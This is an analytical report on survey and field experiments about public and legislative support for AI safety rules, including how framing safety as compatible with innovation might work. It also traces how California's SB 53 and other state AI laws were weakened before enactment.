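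Fathom advises policymakers to present trust and accountability as a competitive advantage, which is a compatibility frame. The advice may be good, but the survey didn't test it, since no group of respondents saw the rules presented that way. Randomised experiments are better suited to testing whether that framing works.

### From a majority to a law

Gallup found that 97% of respondents wanted some rules for AI safety, but only 54% said the government should write them. More respondents wanted independent experts to run safety tests (72%) than wanted the government to (48%). Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so these results do not show support for any particular requirement.

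Support can remain high when a question names a specific duty. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults supported making companies publish safety test results, and the same share wanted independent review before release. Eighty percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system, which could cost a developer far more. This is some evidence that the public would accept rules that go beyond transparency, but Verasight's summary mentions no downside that respondents had to weigh.

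People who accept slower innovation in a survey don't have to give anything up. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll on a different AI question, in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area, but only 23% did if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it would add $50. Support for safety rules might also fall if people expected the rules to make products more expensive or delay medical treatments.

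A stable majority doesn't guarantee a law. About 80% of the Maryland respondents supported tests for decision-making AI in both 2024 and 2025, but Congress has not required them. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would bar states from regulating AI, yet federal politicians keep proposing preemption.

Part of the reason may be that few people vote on the issue. In the institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become more important in politics, but that doesn't show how many would change their vote over an AI bill. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A voter who wants stricter rules but trusts neither party to write them has little reason to switch parties, so a legislator may lose few votes by opposing a popular safety rule.

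## Randomised experiments on how the public responds

Researchers can test whether a message changes people's minds by randomly assigning who sees which message. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average, so a later difference in their answers is probably an effect of the message. A poll alone can show what people think after hearing a message, but not whether the message changed their minds.

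Several research teams have run randomised experiments on AI and regulation. Some varied the features of a proposed rule, and others varied what people read about AI before giving an opinion.

### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals for regulating AI varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

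Respondents saw two proposals side by side, picked one, and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7. They did this nine times, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

Since chance sets the features, safety proposals are no more likely than innovation proposals to involve governments or international rules. Researchers can therefore compare how often each kind wins without the other features distorting the result. They report this as a marginal mean, the average chance that people choose a proposal with a given feature, whatever its other features are:

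marginal mean for safety = times people chose a safety proposal ÷ times they saw one

The marginal means were about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, a gap of about 12 percentage points. Both would have been 50% if purpose made no difference. The gaps for the other two features were about 3 points each.

The 12-point gap understates how often safety wins a direct contest with innovation. The three features allow eight different proposals, and the survey software never showed the same one twice in a pair. Once it had picked the first proposal, three of the remaining seven had the same purpose. In about 43% of pairs, then, respondents were choosing between two safety proposals or two innovation proposals. One of the two always wins, so these pairs contribute a rate of exactly 50% and pull the marginal mean towards the middle. If *s* is the share who chose safety when the purposes differed,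 then:

56.3% ≈ (0.43 × 50%) + (0.57 × *s*), so *s* ≈ 61%

The same calculation for the United States alone gives about 65%, still well below the 80% who chose the safety option in the Gallup and Fox News polls. One reason may be that respondents in the conjoint experiment could also choose a proposal for its other features. Some also paid little attention. About 39% failed a demanding attention test, and the first proposal in a pair won 56% of the time. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

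### Safety against innovation in seven countries

The preference for safety was about as strong for the workplace and policing as for warfare, but it varied widely by country. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred technology firms to governments, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly have produced it.

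| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 |

The estimate for India is particularly imprecise. Few people with little education took the online survey there, so Lundgren and Tallberg gave some of them up to 17 times the weight of an average respondent to make the sample match the population. Without the weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both India and China.

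People can want AI regulation without putting safety first. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI needed regulation at all, Chinese respondents agreed most strongly of the seven countries, averaging 5.6 on a 7-point scale, but they barely distinguished between regulation for safety and regulation for innovation. In the full sample, safety proposals averaged about 4.7 and innovation proposals about 4.5, both above the neutral point of 4, so choosing safety didn't mean rejecting innovation.

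People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly. Leaning left or right made little difference. This fits the American polls in which majorities of both parties supported safety rules.

The preference for safety varied more with social position than with ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg classed people as elite if they had a high education level, a high income and a professional or managerial job. The preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller among these 1,632 people than among the 6,446 who had none of the three. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Country may explain part of the difference, since high incomes and degrees were most common among respondents in India and China, where the preference for safety was weakest.

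If legislators resemble this group, they may find the innovation argument more persuasive than their voters do. But the elite respondents were ordinary members of online survey panels, and few if any would have held office. They also favoured government over company control by 8.6 points more than other people did, so the result does not show that well-off people want less regulation.

The experiment can't test the compatibility frame because every respondent saw safety and innovation presented as alternatives. The questionnaire's introduction said that some proposals aimed to strengthen people's safety, "while other proposals aim to strengthen technological innovation". No proposal could do both, so respondents who thought good safety rules would help innovation couldn't choose that combination. The experiment also had no comparison group that saw a different frame.

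The questionnaire also didn't present safety proposals as slowing innovation. Some of the people who chose safety may have assumed it wouldn't slow innovation, while others may have been willing to accept a delay. The experiment therefore measures which goal people put first, but not how much of one they would give up for the other.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and self-regulation by companies, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. This is a reasonable conclusion about the public's priorities. But the proposals stated purposes without specifying duties, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would support outside audits or licensing. Also, none of the three areas was the development of frontier models.

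### Statements about AI and jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, varied the message instead of the rule. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 3,300 of them read no message, and the rest read one of three statements by an invented politician about automation and AI:

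- **Optimistic:** the technology will raise productivity and create jobs, and the politician will promote it.
- **Pessimistic:** it will worsen working conditions and reduce jobs, and the politician will protect workers.
- **Balanced:** the future is uncertain and could bring both, and the politician will promote the technology and protect workers.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they probably took in more of it than voters would from a speech.

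Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Among those who had read no statement, 64% said yes. Next, participants could say they were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. Among those who had read no statement, 45% were willing. The table shows by how many percentage points each statement changed these figures.

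| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Petition that lost most support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | Pessimistic (−2.3) |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change | None |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | Optimistic (−3.4) |

These are effects on what people said they were willing to do. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign, and the researchers could not link the signatures to the statements people had read.

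The balanced statement therefore made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to say they would sign a petition. One explanation is that people can say politicians should act without deciding how, but have to take a side to sign a petition. Good arguments on both sides may persuade them that the issue matters while leaving them less sure which side to take. The evidence partly supports this, since the fall in willingness to sign came mainly from people who previously had no clear view of AI's effect on jobs.

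Emotion could also matter. In a follow-up survey, people associated the balanced petition with more happiness and less anger and fear than the other two. If anger makes people sign petitions, a reassuring message would get fewer signatures even if more people agreed with it. People may also have seen less need to act once a politician had promised to deal with the problem, though the pessimistic statement also contained a promise and didn't reduce willingness to sign.

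Battiston and colleagues argue that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise voters, which could help explain why parties have said so little about it. Their claim is too broad, because the pessimistic statement had no such effect. The balanced statement did, but almost entirely by making people less willing to sign the petition to promote AI. Willingness to sign the two petitions to protect workers hardly changed overall. A campaigner for regulation might therefore lose few supporters by using a balanced message.

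The balanced statement is the closest these experiments come to a compatibility frame, because it combined promises to promote a technology and to protect people from it. Reading it made people more favourable to intervention and also raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.6 points. A bill that combines safety duties with public computing power, as SB 53 did, might benefit from a similar effect.

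The politician did not say that protecting workers would leave innovation unharmed. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention less than the pessimistic one did, and it isn't clear why. Talk of AI's benefits may have weakened the case for intervention, or people may have responded to the milder prediction about job losses.

The study was also about jobs, and its statements covered industrial robots as well as AI. Protecting workers from replacement is a different aim from preventing a frontier model from causing a disaster, and it would burden different companies. People may also have firmer views about jobs than about testing AI models.

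When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they no longer found a difference between the groups in demand for intervention. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, and the US presidential election had taken place in the meantime. Still, a sponsor who relied on a well-phrased speech would probably need to keep repeating it while the bill was under debate.

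### Messages about benefits and harms

Other researchers have tested whether praising AI reduces support for regulating it, which might happen if hearing about innovation makes people give it more weight.

For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave Americans a short text on either how AI can reduce the energy that buildings use or how much electricity AI consumes. A control group read neither. The 2,142 participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100. The control group's average was about 42.

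The negative text raised support by 5.4 points. The positive text lowered it by 4.2, but not statistically significantly. Both effects are small on a 200-point scale, and much smaller than the effects on people's beliefs. The negative text made people 29 points more pessimistic about AI's environmental impact, and the positive text made them 21 points more optimistic. Evidently, people can change their view of a technology a good deal while changing only slightly how strictly they want it regulated.

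The positive text had a much larger effect on support for subsidies, raising support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues point out that this text was about energy use in buildings, so it closely matched the policy, whereas the negative text was about AI in general. The contrast may therefore come from that match rather than from a general tendency for good news to build support for subsidies. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

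In May 2024, a team of American researchers tested longer messages in a survey of 3,165 people. Some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same topics, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. A control group read only a short definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

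| Outcome | Effect of the benefits article | Effect of the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to have a good effect on jobs, health and other areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Thinks the benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Thinks federal regulation is important | No significant effect | +0.21 |
| Thinks scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No significant effect | +0.31 |

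The researchers expected the benefits article to reduce support for regulation, but it didn't. The risks article increased both that support and agreement with a strong form of precaution, the view that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications.

These results need some caution because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to skim. The article groups may therefore have ended up with more careful people than the control group, which would weaken the randomised comparison. Each article also combined several arguments, so the experiment can't show which of them worked.

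Good news about AI had little effect on support for regulation in all three experiments. It lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points in the jobs experiment and had no statistically significant effect in the other two. This is mildly encouraging for sponsors who want to praise innovation while proposing a safety rule. The evidence is indirect, though, because the messages described what AI can do, while an opponent would say that a particular rule will stop AI from doing it. That claim could reduce support for the rule much more.

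Bad news about AI can also increase support for the most restrictive kind of rule. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) had randomly chosen American participants read about how campaigns use AI to deceive voters, for example by faking videos of candidates. Of those who read nothing, 29% agreed that governments should immediately stop the development and use of powerful AI systems for the time being, compared with 38% of those who read about deception. The group that read about deception also prioritised safety over innovation more strongly than other participants did.

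The message did not mention whether a halt would harm innovation, and it described a problem that a much narrower law could address. Yet it raised support for a ban by 9 points, more than any statement about jobs raised demand for intervention in general. This suggests that a concrete example of harm may increase support for strict rules more than an assurance that the rules would do little harm to innovation, although nobody has compared the two directly.

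Jungherr and colleagues worry that such reactions could lead to sweeping rules that slow useful innovation without reducing the risk much, though their experiment can't show whether a ban would do that. In a further experiment with 4,451 people, participants who learned that a party had used AI deceptively did not think less of that party, even when it was one they opposed. If misusing AI doesn't hurt a party's standing, ignoring demands to regulate it may not hurt much either, which would weaken the link between public opinion and law.

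### A message that turned two goals into rivals

An American survey experiment from 2018, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, came closer to testing whether people can come to see two goals as incompatible. Researchers asked people about two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made an arms race worse. The other was to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

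On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. If people had seen the policies as strict alternatives, they would have tended to accept one and reject the other. But only 29% of those who supported cooperation also supported more military investment, so most people didn't actively want both.

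Before answering, some participants read one of three short news articles. The first argued for staying ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers favoured cooperation over investment, while the other groups supported both about equally.

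The researchers concluded that people who want to warn the public about an arms race need to explain the trade-off between the two policies. That advice is nearly the opposite of the compatibility frame. Telling people they can have everything may not help a campaigner who wants them to give up a popular goal.

The comparison with safety rules is loose. Military investment and cooperation with a rival are both government policies, while innovation is something companies do, and a rule may or may not affect it. Both survey questions also mentioned a drawback, so no one saw a version in which the two goals were compatible. The Hawking article had little effect despite a similar warning, which suggests the result depended on details of the Musk article.

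### The missing comparison

No published experiment on AI appears to randomly tell some people that a safety rule is compatible with innovation and others that the same rule would come at innovation's expense. There is no good substitute in research on other technologies either. Brodeur and colleagues cite a review of 47 studies of environmental messages, which found that attitudes respond more to warnings of harm than to promises of benefit. Those harms and benefits were to the environment, so the finding doesn't show whether people accept a rule more readily when told it won't slow innovation.

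An experiment to fill this gap would need at least four groups, all judging the same bill, such as one that requires outside audits of frontier models before release.

| Group | What it reads about the audit bill |
|---|---|
| No argument | A description of the duty |
| Safety only | Audits could find dangerous faults |
| Compatibility | Audits could find dangerous faults, and they won't slow innovation |
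| Trade-off | Audits could find dangerous faults, and that is worth some delay to innovation |

Researchers need the safety-only group to learn whether a sponsor should mention innovation at all, because comparing only the last two groups would show only which way of mentioning it works better. Lower support in the compatibility group than in the safety-only group would mean that denying a trade-off with innovation had drawn attention to it, while higher support would mean that the reassurance had worked.

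Asking people how much delay they expect from the audits would help show how a message worked. If expected delay fell and support rose, the message probably worked by ordinary persuasion, and a credible report that audits take six months could undo the effect. If support rose while expected delay stayed the same, the message more likely changed how much innovation mattered to people.

The experiment would also need a rule that demands little of developers, such as a duty to publish safety plans, and a second stage in which all participants consider a stricter bill that would openly delay new models. If people who had read the compatibility message were more likely to reject the stricter bill, that would be direct evidence for narrowing. No existing experiment measures this carry-over from one rule to the next.

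Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that about 70% of people support each rule and that the compatibility message adds 5 percentage points of support for safety plans but none for audits. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 2,600 people in each of four groups, or slightly more than 10,000 in total, which is close to the size of the jobs experiment. They could use fewer people if each person judged several bills, as in a conjoint design, though people might then notice what the researchers were varying.

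Half of the participants should also read an opponent's reply, such as a warning that audits will send companies abroad. The compatibility message could be especially vulnerable, because one believable example of a delayed product contradicts it. The same example would do less damage to a sponsor who has already admitted to some delay.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only public opinion, so researchers need separate experiments to test whether politicians respond the same way.

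## How legislators respond to competing frames

The main experiment on how legislators respond to AI frames measured their attention. Evidence on their positions and votes comes from surveys, hearings and roll calls.

### An email experiment

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023) describes an experiment from late 2021, in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of those in the United States. Each office received one of six emails at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. The emails told a story, offered expert information or, in the control group, only described the think tank. Each also emphasised either technological competition or the ethics of AI. One story was about US-China rivalry, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after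 a facial recognition error.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, the figures would be about 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories.

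Legislators engaged as much with the ethical emails as with the economic ones. Schiff and Schiff report that this held for both parties, and they found it surprising because policymakers so often discuss AI as a tool of innovation. A sponsor who wants colleagues to notice a safety problem may therefore not need to present it as an economic one.

But none of the six emails was designed to test whether a safety rule would harm innovation. The experiment compared two subjects, and a legislator could read about either without thinking they were in conflict. Every email also used a frame, so the experiment can't show whether either frame attracted more attention than a neutral message would have.

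### Why a click is not a vote

Clicking a link takes a second and commits a legislator to nothing. An opponent of regulation might click on the Williams story to prepare a reply, and in some offices an aide probably clicked instead of the legislator. Voting means publicly accepting or rejecting a specific text after lobbyists and party leaders have made their demands.

Experiments on subjects other than AI show that legislators' attention can be a poor guide to their support. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, by Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), found that narrative messages can reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies.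 Both studies are reasons not to read the 28% and 34% increases as growing support for regulation.

### Which frames reached Congress

Schiff's study of Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019 seems to conflict with the email experiment. Public talk of AI's economic promise predicted attention in Congress, but talk of its ethical risks did not. The public messages all carried the hashtag #AI, and Schiff also collected 5,773 New York Times articles. Software marked each text as using an innovation, ethics or competition frame if it contained at least one word from that frame's list, so a text could count towards several frames.

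The table shows how much messages from Congress rose in weeks when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly number typically varied. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if none existed.

| Frame | Average weekly messages from Congress | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages about AI | 6.66 | 22% | 0.003 |
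| Innovation | 2.28 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition with other countries | 0.81 | 4% | 0.733 |

The ethics result is nonzero but not statistically significant. Judging by the p-values, both estimates are so imprecise that the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that economic talk moves Congress more than ethical talk does, so it conflicts less with the email experiment than it first appears to. A second model, which let the public, Congress and the newspaper influence one another over the following two weeks, produced a similar pattern.

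The ethics frame's share of messages about AI from members of Congress rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, overtaking the innovation frame. Its share of public messages rose only from about 5 or 6% to 8%. Those public messages came from people who use the hashtag #AI, who are a poor sample of the public because many are probably enthusiasts or work in the industry.

More discussion of ethics does not necessarily change priorities. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) concluded that discussion of social and ethical issues in AI policy remained partly superficial and had been partly absorbed into concerns about innovation and competition.

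### What made AI partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked legislators for their opinions and then studied what legislators did with real bills. They sent survey invitations to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. The sample resembled the full population in most respects, but it had too many Republicans and nobody from California or Texas. Because only about 2% responded, legislators interested in AI may also be overrepresented.

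When legislators had to choose between two statements, 73% chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were "a major concern" over the one that its benefits for innovation were "tremendous" and its risks fairly easy to address. The parties barely differed, at 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. But the more popular statement was only that "efforts to innovate" should take the risks more seriously, so a legislator could choose it without accepting any loss of innovation.

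In another question, legislators chose whether regulation was necessary to minimise risks or would "stifle innovation". Republicans were somewhat more likely to choose the second answer, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.09). With only about 43 Democrats in the sample, the survey could easily miss a real gap of 15 percentage points. Across 12 questions, the main division was between legislators who stressed innovation and those who stressed ethics and regulation, and it was only weakly related to party.

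The parties disagreed more about what the government should do. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans were 31 points less likely to support increasing the government's expertise in AI. But the parties did not differ significantly in their support for requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products, which was 45% overall.

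Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can make a new issue partisan:

- **Problem definition:** what supporters say is wrong, such as secrecy or racial bias.
- **Policy tool:** what the bill requires, and how large a role it gives the government.
- **Stakeholders:** who campaigns for and against it.
- **Policy area:** which existing field, such as policing or consumer protection, legislators associate it with.

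They traced these triggers through hearings and votes on five measures.

| Measure | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers tell applicants that AI will analyse their video interviews, and get their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that use only AI to decide who gets an in-person interview report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
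| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their systems for discrimination and report the results | Party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and schools pause purchases of facial recognition tools | Republicans divided |

The four triggers do not include harm to innovation. It could enter a debate through the way the problem is defined or through company lobbyists, but the partisan disputes in these cases were mainly about racial discrimination and the role of government. The closest argument to an innovation objection came up in Illinois in 2021, when critics said that reporting would burden small businesses. They were objecting to the cost of compliance, which may or may not affect innovation.

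Idaho legislators weakened a bill as its supporters reframed it. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then emphasised transparency, and legislators removed the bill's most demanding requirement, which was to show that the software was free from bias. The bill won unanimous support. The new frame may not have been the cause, because legislators also doubted that anyone could carry out the bias test. Bail insurers, who lose business when courts release defendants without bail, had also helped write the bill and wanted some version of it to pass.

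The Illinois measures fit the widening hypothesis better, because the state followed a mild law in 2019 with a more demanding one in 2021. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the second as "dipping our toe in the water". But Representative Flowers, a Democrat, argued that notice alone might not address discrimination and could help employers justify using AI. Jacobson and colleagues describe agreement on mild rules as a possible "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may see such a rule as a first step, while Republicans may accept it to prevent a stricter one.

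Colorado's two measures suggest that who makes an argument can matter as much as how it is worded. Ten insurance associations opposed the 2021 insurance bill or sought large exemptions, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported the pause on facial recognition and only two witnesses opposed it, one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Some Republicans then voted for a stricter kind of rule than the one their party had rejected a year earlier. But the pause restricted public bodies, while the insurance law regulated private companies, so the witnesses may not explain the difference in votes.

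The researchers studied only measures that became law. If fear of harming innovation killed other bills, this selection would hide it.

### How legislators voted

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) analysed 32 final votes on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Two coders separated consumer-protection bills from the rest, most of which promoted economic development. The second group included a Utah bill that created a partnership between universities and companies.

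Democrats had an estimated 99.8% probability of voting for a consumer-protection bill, compared with 84% for Republicans. More conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes. The parties did not clearly differ on the other bills. Most Republicans supported even the consumer-protection bills, but bills that reach a final vote usually pass. States enacted only 27 of the 181 AI bills in the researchers' database.

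The 16-point gap can't show that a consumer-protection frame puts Republicans off. The coders looked for language about protecting people, but bills with such language also tended to impose duties, and Republicans may have objected to the duties rather than the language. Describing the same bills as good for innovation might not have won them over.

States were less likely to propose or adopt AI laws when unemployment or national inflation was high. The researchers suggest that legislators worried about how AI policy would look to voters who feared for their jobs. But when bills came to a vote, legislators were no less likely to vote yes in hard times, and in some models they were more likely to.

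Economic fears may therefore have most of their influence before the final vote, when sponsors and leaders decide which bills to advance. Arguments about innovation could work the same way, and roll-call votes wouldn't show their influence. The inflation result is weaker evidence than the unemployment result because every state had the same inflation figure each year, so the data can't easily separate the effect of inflation from that of other national events, such as the pandemic.

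### What changed after 2021

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Republicans were already consistently less supportive of government regulation, and of policies on specific problems such as safety and unemployment. The parties disagreed less about AI's likely effects than about policy. Officials also felt uncertain about those effects and unprepared to make decisions about AI, which may have made them easier for a frame to sway. But the surveys didn't randomly assign officials to hear different arguments, so they can't show whether any frame did.

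State legislators now have far more experience with AI policy than those who received the emails in 2021. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a database with 1,065 state AI bills active that year. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, Parinandi calls his study "already dated" because it ended in 2022. An email that introduced a legislator to AI in 2021 might now be one of dozens about bills the legislator has already taken a side on. Chong's research suggests that such a legislator would be harder to persuade.

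How state legislators divide by party still depends on the type of AI rule. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar systems that year, while rules for frontier models had advanced mainly in Democratic states. A frame that helps a chatbot law pass in both parties' states may not help a rule on frontier models.

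The argument that regulation harms innovation now seems more partisan in Congress than it was in the 2021 survey of state legislators. The journalist Anusha Mathur classified 256 members of Congress by their statements and bills in 2026 for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. Representative Vince Fong, a Republican, told her that the additional regulation Democrats wanted "will stifle innovation".

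Mathur's method exaggerates the conflict between liking AI and wanting to regulate it, because she usually counted members who had sponsored safeguards as critical of AI. When she contacted members' offices, several objected that their members wanted to encourage innovation as well as protect people, and she moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical category. Presenting innovation and safety as compatible can therefore help politicians avoid seeming hostile to AI, but the objections don't show which duties those members would vote for.

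None of this research isolates the effect of a compatibility frame on a legislator's vote. The email experiment shows that an ethical message can get as much attention as an economic one. The surveys show that positions vary with party and the proposed policy tool, and the roll calls show that party mattered most on consumer protection. These patterns could occur if frames have no effect on votes, but also if sponsors change both a bill's frame and the duties it imposes before a vote, as in Idaho.

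Adam Zelizer, one of the researchers behind the lobbying experiments, has used a method that could help separate these explanations. He told the Niskanen Center that he met with about 75 legislators in a southern state and gave them information on randomly chosen bills to see whether their positions changed. Researchers could do the same with AI bills, randomly presenting audits as harmless to innovation or as worth some delay, and then record who sponsored or voted for the bills. A version as large as the public experiment proposed earlier would need more than 10,000 participants, which is more than there are state legislators, so each legislator would have to consider several bills.

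## What happened to safety provisions in California, New York and Colorado

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills and defended both as compatible with innovation, but the duties they contained were very different.

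Legislators in New York and Colorado also passed demanding AI laws, then cut them back before they took effect. In Virginia, the governor vetoed a bill much like Colorado's, and no version of it became law.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and imposed duties on the companies that supplied the computing power for training. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen their work. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have submitted safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held a developer liable when a model under its direct control harmed or imminently threatened the public. Developers would also have needed a way to turn such models off. According to the San Francisco Public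 Press, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He added that the bill might end up "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model and lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

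SB 53 addressed the complaints about strictness and evidence. It doesn't set safety standards for companies, and Wiener based it on a report by experts Newsom convened after the veto. But its coverage is even narrower, because its fullest duties apply only to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Three business groups objected to this before the final vote, in a joint letter quoted in California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the official Assembly analysis. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model, and said Newsom's own experts had advised against thresholds based on company size. Newsom signed the bill anyway. Either coverage was not the main reason for his earlier veto, or it mattered less to him once the duties were lighter.

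Newsom described both decisions as a matter of balance. In his veto message he called for "a delicate balance", and when he signed SB 53 he said, "This legislation strikes that balance," according to the Office of the Governor of California. In his signing statement, he also said that the law was "protecting our residents today" and would put pressure on Washington to adopt national standards. Sponsors can learn little from these statements about which duties Newsom would accept, since he never said how much lost innovation a given gain in safety would justify.

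### What SB 53 lost in its last weeks

Wiener added the frontier model rules to SB 53 in July 2025, soon after the experts published their final report. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, large developers would have had to publish detailed protocols for testing their models and reducing catastrophic risks. Legislators weakened the bill on 29 August and again on 5 September. The Assembly passed it a week later by 57 votes to 7, and the Senate then passed it by 29 to 8.

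The most important provision deleted was a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Newsom's experts had recommended outside checks, so their advice can't have been the reason for deleting it. The signed text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to state how far they were involved in evaluating each new model. A company could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none.

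Legislators also narrowed the duty to report stolen model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The July draft would have required companies to report thefts and unauthorised changes that could create safety risks, but the signed law requires a report only if they result in death or injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, told the Public Press that such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag". Her criticism is convincing, because a report is most useful before anyone uses the stolen model to cause harm.

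SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see safety plans in full. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they explain each kind of redaction and keep the original for five years. The law gives officials no power to inspect the original. The state Chamber of Commerce had argued that companies shouldn't have to justify their redactions. The five-year rule might still help the attorney general in a lawsuit, because a court can order a company to hand over documents.

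The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is very little to the five Bay Area companies that the law covers, which had a combined value of nearly $5.7 trillion. The penalty is for breaking the law's own rules, such as failing to publish a plan or report an incident, and the law leaves companies' other legal liabilities in place. The Public Press was therefore misleading when it calculated that the penalty values each life in a disaster that kills 50 people at $20,000.

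Whistleblower protection no longer covers contractors. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Covered employees have fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

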